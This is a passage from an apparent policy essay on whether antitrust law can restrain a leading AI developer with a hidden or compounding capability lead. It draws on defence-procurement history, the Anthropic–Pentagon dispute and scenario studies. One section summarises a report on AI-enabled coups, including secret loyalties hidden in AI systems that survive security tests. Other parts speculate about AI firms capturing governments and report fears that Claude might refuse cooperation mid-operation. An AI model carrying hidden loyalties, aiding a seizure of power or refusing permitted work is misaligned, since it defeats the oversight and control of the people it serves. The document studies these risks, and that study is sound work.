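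Political influence over antitrust enforcement is still a concern. In June 2025 the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, days before trial. The next month it dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that lobbyists had corrupted the process, while the department defended the settlement on its merits. The Tunney Act let a judge review that settlement. The act does not apply when the government decides not to sue or abandons a case altogether, as an appeals court confirmed after officials dropped the *IBM* suit in 1982.

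## Whether antitrust can reach military power

A government may also drop an antitrust case because it thinks national security matters more. In January 1953 President Harry Truman ended a criminal investigation of an international oil cartel for that reason and left the Justice Department to bring a civil suit instead. A frontier developer could make itself useful to the armed forces and hope for similar treatment. Its models might also give it military power, such as the ability to shut down another country's power grid, and antitrust law has no rule against a firm having such power.

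### Selling a weapon and having one

The Sherman Act covers restraints of "trade or commerce". If Leadco sold its best model's hacking skills to several armies, the sales would be commerce, and a court could define a market for them. If Leadco kept those skills to itself, a court would have no sales to examine. If it attacked a power grid, prosecutors would charge it with a crime, and it would hardly matter whether the attack had also hurt a competitor.

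Public bodies largely escape antitrust law when they act as governments. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected a mail-sack maker's antitrust suit against the US Postal Service, because the service is part of the federal government, which is not liable under the Sherman Act. The same reasoning would protect the Army. EU competition law applies only to bodies engaged in economic activity. The Court of Justice held in 1994 that Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic, was not engaged in economic activity when it policed airspace. In 2006 it held the same of public hospitals buying supplies for a free health service. An army buying AI would probably fall outside EU competition law too.

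A private company that works for a government can share some of this protection. Network Solutions, which registered internet addresses under an agreement with the US government, refused in the 1990s to add new address endings that would compete with ".com". The Second Circuit held in 2000 that the company was not liable because the government had told it not to add them. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 1973 that officials who sign contracts cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act, and in 1940 that oil companies gained no immunity from the fact that officials may have "winked at" their price fixing. Leadco would have a good defence if the Pentagon ordered it in writing not to supply foreign customers, but not if it shut its rivals out of the chip supply and argued that some generals approved.

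The British East India Company is probably the clearest example of a trading company with an army. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. Opening these markets to competitors did not disarm the company, which went on governing much of India with more than 200,000 soldiers. It lost them only in 1858, when Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown after a rebellion.

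### The Pentagon and AT&T

In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the government to drop the Justice Department's case against AT&T, and his officials prepared a study that went to the President. They concluded that the armed forces needed AT&T to continue as "a regulated ... monopoly" that planned and ran the whole telephone network. They also thought the Justice Department did not understand how the network worked in an emergency.

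When AT&T offered the study as evidence, Judge Harold Greene examined its origins. His ruling in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1981) describes at least three meetings at which AT&T employees contributed ideas, and a "box full" of materials they supplied. AT&T staff also reviewed the finished text and were well satisfied with it. Nobody at the Pentagon's communications agency seemed to have the technical skill to check the company's data. Greene admitted the study because the Pentagon had held the same opinion since at least 1956, when an earlier antitrust case against AT&T was settled partly for defence reasons. But he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study.

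The Pentagon lost partly because the decision fell to William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division. The two officials above him had conflicts of interest and withdrew from the case, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Baxter had declared that he would "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases*, and President Reagan did not overrule him. The settlement separated 22 local telephone companies, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Overhaul of AT&T begins as judge dismisses suit* put at two-thirds of AT&T's assets. The Pentagon did get a concession requiring the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

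A defence department would find Leadco's claims even harder to check. Engineers outside AT&T understood telephone networks, but nobody outside Leadco would have used its best model. If the President asked whether a breakup would weaken the armed forces, officials would have to rely on Leadco for much of the answer unless the government had run its own tests of the model.

### When the military wants rivals

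The Pentagon has opposed concentration as well as defended it. In 1993 it told defence executives that budgets were falling and that it expected their companies to merge. By the late 1990s, 51 major contractors had become five. In 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman. Both made military aircraft and electronics, and Northrop also sold equipment to Lockheed's competitors. The Justice Department sued to block the deal in March 1998 with the Pentagon's support, and Lockheed abandoned it in July, before trial.

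The armed forces were the main customer, so the government was protecting itself as a buyer. That made the case fairly ordinary, with sales, prices and a proposed merger to examine. Officials could explain from experience what they would lose with one fewer bidder.

In 2006, by contrast, the Pentagon supported a plan by Lockheed and Boeing to combine their rocket businesses into one company, United Launch Alliance. The FTC expected the venture to reduce competition but allowed it, with conditions, because the Pentagon argued that it would make military launches more reliable. The new company had no competitor for the military's larger launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in May 2015.

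In both cases the antitrust agencies largely followed the military customer's view. A defence department could therefore be a strong ally of a prosecutor if it wanted several AI suppliers, or a strong opponent if it had come to rely on Leadco.

### An antitrust defence for national security

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets companies cooperate for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. White & Case (2020) describes the original version as granting sweeping immunity for anything the President requested under a voluntary agreement. Within a year the government had approved 30 agreements, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that companies can raise if sued.

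Section 708, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sets strict conditions for that defence:

- The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and the government must initiate and actively supervise the agreement.
- The Attorney General must find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose.
- An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.
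- A company that raises the defence has to prove that it acted within the agreement, and it loses the defence if its purpose was to break antitrust law.

Agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act can cover more than weapons, because the act's definition of "national defense" includes preparing for and recovering from emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic (Congressional Research Service, *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act*, 2020). President Trump has authorized the use of section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, said these agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion'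 through Defense Production Act*, 2026). No court has published a decision on how far the antitrust protection extends.

The defence would not help Leadco much, because it covers action under an agreement with other companies and Leadco would be excluding rivals by itself. It could help the rivals if a president worried about dependence on one developer sponsored an agreement for them to pool chips and research, though the participants must be reasonably representative of the industry.

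Section 708 might also protect an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to pace their work until safety research caught up. An agreement to do so would carry the same risk under section 1 as a joint pause, and an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Section 708 cannot work without the President, so this administration is unlikely to use it for a slowdown.

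### The race with China and the White House accord

American policy since 2025 has treated AI largely as a race with China. In its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, the administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous president and reconsider past orders so that they did not burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 consumer protection order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews.

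The effect on antitrust is harder to trace. According to press reports in 2025, intelligence officials urged the Justice Department to settle its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper so that the merged company could compete better with China's Huawei. That would be a direct effect, but the lobbying around the case makes it hard to say what decided the outcome. The government has also kept seeking stronger remedies against Google, one of the country's leading AI developers, which it would not have done if its policy were simply to protect AI leaders.

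On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies are to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee consider the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it.

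AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the text it criticizes is 308 words long and includes no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It mainly objects to a line saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The six companies already have safety teams and board oversight, so a law on that model would cost them little but could be expensive for smaller developers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, attended the summit lunch and has described the big developers' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors.

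That criticism may turn out to be right, but it depends on a law not yet written, and a law that exempted small developers would avoid the problem. The accord has a simpler weakness, which is that the reports go to each company's own directors, who would be the least likely to object if their company had a decisive lead. A law based on the accord could require companies to send the same reports to the government, which would then at least know what Leadco's best model could do.

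### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, has shown how a government can treat an AI developer that resists it. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

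On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

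Two courts then ruled under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She pointed out that officials had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before they declared it a danger. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law refers to "any person", while the one Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority therefore did not require bad intent. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C.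 Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. If that was the episode at the Centers for Disease Control that Lin described, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

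The government acted within three days and without having to define a market, which no antitrust authority could do. But it could do without Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. If only Leadco could do the work, excluding it would hurt the Pentagon too, and officials would be more tempted to compel it to supply its model. That would give the executive branch Leadco's best model without the company's limits on its use, so the military power would move to the government and might become harder for courts or voters to control.

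People disagree about whether a company should be able to set such limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic argues that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Competition favours the Pentagon, because a developer that refuses a use will lose the contract to one that accepts it.

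Several other laws apply to military capability regardless of a company's market share. Procurement rules let the armed forces choose suppliers and set conditions. Export controls can stop a company from sending advanced chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', though it is unsettled whether the government could force a developer to drop its terms of use. Criminal law covers hacking, biological weapons and conspiracies to overthrow the government by force. Emergency powers are also limited. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. None of these laws limits how capable a model a company may train for its own use.

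### The national champion

Supporters of a national champion want the government to leave a leading company alone, or even help it, because they think restraining it would help foreign rivals. In AI, they can argue that a leader needs enormous computing power, that a breakup would divide its researchers, and that a military lead lost to China might be impossible to recover. In 2021, 12 former national security officials made a similar argument against antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. Politico reported that all of them had ties to the industry, which recalls AT&T's part in the Pentagon's study.

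The argument that a firm should be allowed to grow so it can compete with foreign rivals has failed before. The French and German governments supported a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, partly to create a European competitor to China's CRRC. The European Commission blocked it in 2019 because it would have raised prices for railways and because the Commission saw little prospect of Chinese companies entering the European market soon. A train buyer can wait to see whether a Chinese competitor arrives, but a defence ministry may not want to take that risk with AI.

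The strength of the argument depends on how much a remedy would slow the leader. Suppose Leadco is 18 months ahead of the next American developer and 24 months ahead of the best Chinese one, and all three progress at the same pace. A breakup that slowed Leadco by a quarter for four years would set it back 12 months, leaving it 12 months ahead of the Chinese developer. If the breakup slowed Leadco by half over the same period, the Chinese developer would catch up with it, and the other American developer would be six months ahead of both. The American lead over China would have shrunk from 24 months to six, which a defence ministry could reasonably consider a serious loss.

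An order against exclusive chip contracts might not slow Leadco at all, and it could speed up the other American developers. The national champion argument therefore gives little reason to oppose one. The argument also assumes that the champion will serve its country, but a company with a decisive lead could, by definition, refuse.

Dependence on a single supplier is a risk even when the supplier is loyal. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites national security as a reason to oppose concentration, because the failure of one company or one location could damage critical infrastructure. A supplier can also make its own military decisions. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of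 the war. Ukraine had no comparable alternative.

A second supplier reduces that risk only if its product is nearly as good as the leader's. Governments can pay to keep one in business, as the US Air Force did in the 1980s when it split its fighter engine orders between two manufacturers. Antitrust law can stop a leader from cutting off the second supplier's access to chips or customers, but a defence ministry would have to place the orders.

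## What scenario studies say about acting in time

An antitrust authority can protect a second supplier only while that supplier can still compete. How long that lasts depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI will improve and whether the leader will sell its best model. Scenario studies assume answers to these questions and work out what would follow.

### Six variables

In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield ask whether EU competition law would still work if AI changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They developed the idea into a conference paper in 2023.

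They use four tests. The law has to cover the conduct, which it might not if the developer could claim a state's immunity. Courts have to be able to apply it as lawmakers intended, without gaps. Leadco's unsold model would be such a gap. Regulators need enough independence, money and expertise to detect a breach and win the case. The remedy has to address the harm.

Hua and Belfield then vary six features of AI development one at a time.

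| Feature | Law easier to enforce | Law harder to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI | Lower | High enough to help a company hide what it does |
| Speed of progress | Gradual | Sudden |
| Scarcest input | Computing power | Data or talent |
| Design of the AI | Many separate services | One general agent |
| Number of developers | One clear leader | Many of similar strength |
| Type of developer | Private company | A state, or a company that acts like one |

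Speed weakens enforcement because new kinds of conduct may fall outside existing rules, and a fine several years later cannot bring back competitors that have already left. A company with highly capable AI could use it to conceal a cartel or the extent of its market power. Visible wealth might attract more scrutiny, but a company that grew rich without many people noticing might gain so much influence over regulators that they lost the will to bring a case.

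Hua and Belfield think a single leading developer would be easier to prosecute, because an authority could more easily prove its market power and would examine its acquisitions more strictly. They also warn that concentrating so much wealth and technology in one company could make the law harder to enforce, and they do not say which effect would be stronger. The advantage for prosecutors also depends on the leader selling its best model.

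Their point about computing power is more useful against a hidden lead, because an authority can count chips and a court can order a company to give some up. A similar order covering employees or data would be harder to carry out, since talented employees can leave and transferring data raises privacy problems.

Hua and Belfield conclude that the law stays strong in many of their scenarios, but that doesn't mean it will probably stay strong. Six features with two settings each make 64 combinations. If the law worked in 40 of them, its chance of success wouldn't necessarily be 62.5%, because some combinations are much likelier than others. The bad settings may also occur together. For example, a developer whose AI sped up its own research would have both high capability and fast progress. Scenarios can help identify the conditions under which a law would fail, but estimating the odds of those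 conditions requires other evidence.

### The 2019 exchange about antitrust

Wei Dai's essay on AI-run companies started a disagreement about whether antitrust law would restrain them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the essay should mainly make people worry about authoritarian governments. He was less worried about companies because "we already have institutions that prevent companies from gaining too much power". When someone asked which institutions he meant, he named governments, "and specifically antitrust law".

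The sceptic, apparently the forum user Raemon, guessed that the US government acts on new technology about ten years late. Even if AI advanced fairly gradually, Raemon expected one or several companies to gain unprecedented power within two or three years. Raemon thought that by the time officials had decided what to do, the companies would have taken over the government, captured it more deeply than any previous industry, or made it irrelevant. Shah replied that the stakes were higher than with earlier technologies and that even the industry seemed somewhat in favour of regulation. He came to see the pessimistic story as plausible and agreed to qualify his claim, though he would still bet against that story.

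Neither of them had data, and Raemon called the ten years a rough guess based on news stories. Later cases give each some support. The FTC sued over Instagram eight years after Facebook bought it, close to Raemon's estimate, but the European Commission acted against Meta's WhatsApp ban within eight months. If a company needed two or three years to become too powerful, a court as fast as the one in *Microsoft* could rule in time, but the appeals would probably finish too late.

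The two also discussed whether an AI company could build up its power in a poor, easily corrupted country that American antitrust law could not reach. Shah objected that the researchers would refuse to move there. The other replied that a company with human-level AI would need few researchers, since it could run automated mines and factories with a few human figureheads.

Wei Dai doubted antitrust for a different reason. Countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies make their economies less efficient, and inefficient countries fall behind. If giant AI-run companies were efficient, competition between countries would push governments to drop the limits. Shah thought antitrust survived mainly because voters fear concentrated power. He also doubted that countries face the same pressure as companies, because a country with slower growth does not go out of business. Some of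 the pressure Wei Dai predicted has appeared in American policy since 2025, in the argument that restraining AI leaders would help China. But the same government has continued to seek tougher remedies against Google.

They also disagreed about mergers. Wei Dai thought existing monopolies in different industries could legally merge, since this would not reduce competition in either. Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law, though he said he would want to ask a lawyer. In Europe, the *Booking* judgment of 2026 supports Shah's guess, because the court let the Commission block a merger between companies that barely competed.

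### Power that does not need a dominant share

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes three ways AI could concentrate power. He presents them as a worst case, a "tail risk" that might be unlikely.

The first scenario depends on the leading companies being protected from competitors who might otherwise catch up cheaply. Governments, worried about foreign rivals and desperate for growth, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and help to finance them. Cheap capital then lets those companies buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and makers of business software. They can raise prices once their customers have laid off the workers who did the work before, and they can punish a customer by cutting it off or by giving it a worse AI agent, which the customer might find hard to prove. Antitrust law could deal with much of this, including the acquisitions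 and any collusion on prices. But Carvalho expects governments to pick winners and perhaps exempt them from some antitrust provisions, in which case faster courts would not help.

Carvalho's other two mechanisms would work even if many AI companies competed. In the first, rich and powerful people lose their reason to share wealth and power. Carvalho argues that they accepted public education, welfare and wider democracy partly because they needed workers and feared strikes and unrest. AI and robots could remove that need and much of that fear. In the second, people who expect AI to outperform them stop learning difficult skills, so human productivity falls and employers replace people even sooner.

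Competition could make both of these worse by making AI cheaper and speeding up its adoption. An authority that compared prices, quality and market shares might conclude that the market was working well. Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool, but that description fits the first mechanism much better than the other two.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about a quicker seizure of power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials who refuse can stop it. The report describes three ways AI could remove that safeguard:

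- A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone at an AI developer gives its systems a secret loyalty, which could survive security tests and show itself only after an army had started using them.
- A few people at a developer or in government have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons.

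"AI-Enabled Coups," by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies three risk factors for a seizure of power: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The third comes close to a decisive capability lead, but none of them requires market dominance. A company that supplied a tenth of an army's robots could build in a secret loyalty, and no antitrust authority would have a reason to investigate. The paper recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules against misuse, wider access to the strongest systems, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Antitrust law can help with the last by keeping the suppliers independent.

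### A lead of a few months

How soon an antitrust authority would have to act depends on the kind of lead. If a developer sells its best model and stays about four months ahead of several rivals, Goldstein and Salib expect cheaper followers to limit what it can charge, so it probably has no monopoly power. A case against the lead itself would fail, and the ranking might change before a judge heard the case. The authority's job would be to keep the followers in business.

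Merger control would work fastest, because if the leader tried to buy a follower in a deal large enough to report, it would have to wait before completing the purchase. Exclusive contracts with chipmakers or cloud companies would take longer to challenge, though section 1 of the Sherman Act covers them even if the buyer is not a monopolist.

The authority would have plenty of evidence from merger filings, contracts, prices, tests of the models, which anyone could run, and complaints from the followers. It could most easily miss a deal that nobody had to report. If the leader licensed a follower's technology and hired its best researchers, as Google did with Windsurf, it could extend its lead without filing anything. To act in time, the authority would have to watch these hires as closely as acquisitions.

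### An 18-month lead with the model on sale

If Leadco sold its best model instead of hiding it, its share of spending on model access might rise from 50% to 70% within a year, because no other model would be as good. An authority could then buy access, compare the model with its rivals and define a market. It could not easily do these things for a hidden model.

If Leadco and its rivals improve at the same pace, an 18-month lead will still be 18 months in four years. The authority's deadline is the moment when Leadco could safely ignore its orders. Nobody can predict when that will be, so the best the authority can do is act early.

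Suppose Leadco cuts off the makers of competing apps. If the European Commission moved as fast as it did against Meta, it would open a case after about two months and issue an interim order after about eight. Britain's CMA needed nine months to designate Google in search, so it could perhaps impose duties on Leadco during the second year. It would first have to find that Leadco's power was entrenched, which would be easier with evidence that no rival had narrowed the gap. In the United States, if the investigation took a year and the case moved as quickly as *Microsoft*, a court would rule on liability after about 35 months and decide the remedy later. A judge could grant a preliminary injunction sooner, but that is rare in monopolization cases.

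These orders could restore app makers' access or free chips that Leadco had tied up in exclusive contracts. They would not directly reduce Leadco's technical lead, but they might shorten it indirectly, because customers and chips would help followers pay for research and run experiments. An authority could check whether the lead was shrinking by testing each new model as it came out.

### A hidden lead that compounds

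The hardest case for antitrust could begin with a small lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead, uses its best model internally and sells a weaker one that ranks second or third. Each extra month of capability speeds up its research by 5%, as in the simple model of two developers. The table gives the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, in months of progress at the old pace, at the end of four procedures if officials began each one on the first day.

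| Procedure | Time taken | Gap if the rival learns nothing from the leader | Gap if it closes 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order as fast as the one against Meta | 8 months | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| British market investigation | 18 months | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| American liability ruling as fast as *Microsoft* | 23 months | 18.4 | 11.8 |
| New law as fast as the Digital Markets Act | 39 months | 40 | 19 |

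If officials took a year to notice, the figures in the third column would be about 1.8 times as large. Nobody has measured the 5% rate, so the table can show only how much delay would matter if the lead compounded that quickly. The table also makes the first three procedures look more effective than they may be, because they need a market or an illegal act and the hidden model might involve neither.

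Officials could start with chips. The leader has to buy them, so there is a market for chips even though there is none for the model. If the leader's contracts barred chipmakers from supplying its rivals, the Commission could treat the leader as a dominant buyer and might issue an interim order within about eight months. The order would protect the rivals' research without officials having to prove anything about the hidden model. But if the leader only bought a lot of chips and used them, there would be no illegal contract to end.

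Chip records would also be good evidence of a hidden lead. An authority could estimate how much computing power the developer's paying customers used and compare it with how much the developer had bought. A large difference would suggest heavy internal use, though it could also mean the developer was training its next product or had bought too much.

To find out which, officials would need internal records. The FTC could demand them through a study, as it did with the AI partnerships in 2024. It could ask when each unreleased model finished training, how it scored on the company's own tests and how much research AI systems did without help. METR needed 11 weeks to examine similar records at Anthropic, but the FTC took a year to publish its partnership report, and over a year the gap in the table would grow from six months to almost 11 months. The FTC could share its findings with Congress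 before publishing them. If the records showed that the developer had built a compounding lead through its own research, it would not have broken antitrust law, and lawmakers would have to decide what to do.

### Rivals who want to slow down

Developers may also want to slow down together, and antitrust law can stop them. Felstead tests this with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its maker stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models too. They start again when they have adequate safety precautions. A signed contract to do this could be illegal *per se*, while a developer that paused alone would run little legal risk. Felstead also considers having each developer sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor. One company's failed test would still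 stop another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the more lenient rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Courts sometimes use the rule of reason for agreements that a product cannot exist without. College sports teams, for instance, must agree on rules before they can play each other. An AI developer could argue that nobody can safely build very powerful models without similar cooperation. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, so this argument would be risky.

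The threat of a lawsuit may discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased ones. Such tests would also help reveal hidden leads, since at least one outsider would see how capable the models were.

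Felstead surveys several possible reforms. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already lets courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, but Felstead would allow them if they dealt with a specific danger, lasted a limited time and were open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a planned agreement.

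In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation. In March 2026 Felstead thought the agency might be willing to write new ones, but that looks less likely now that the administration has dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging".

Under the present rules, a developer with a large lead can pause most easily. Leadco could decide alone to stop for six months and still be 12 months ahead. If five developers were only a few weeks apart, any one that stopped alone would fall behind. The law therefore makes a pause hardest in the industry where power is most widely shared.

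Rivals who wanted to pool their research to catch up with Leadco would have fewer antitrust problems. American courts would probably weigh the benefits of a joint project, and EU rules exempt most joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%.

Section 1's ban on agreements can also be useful. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks an agreement to do this could violate section 1. If a follower joined a leader whose advantage was already compounding, the leader would gain the follower's staff and perhaps its chips, and the public would lose a competitor that might have caught up.

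An exemption would therefore have to distinguish between kinds of pause. If every developer stopped for a year, Leadco would still be 18 months ahead, so officials' suspicions of "moat-digging" would have some basis. If developers instead agreed not to go beyond the capability Leadco had already reached, its rivals could keep working and would catch up in about 18 months.
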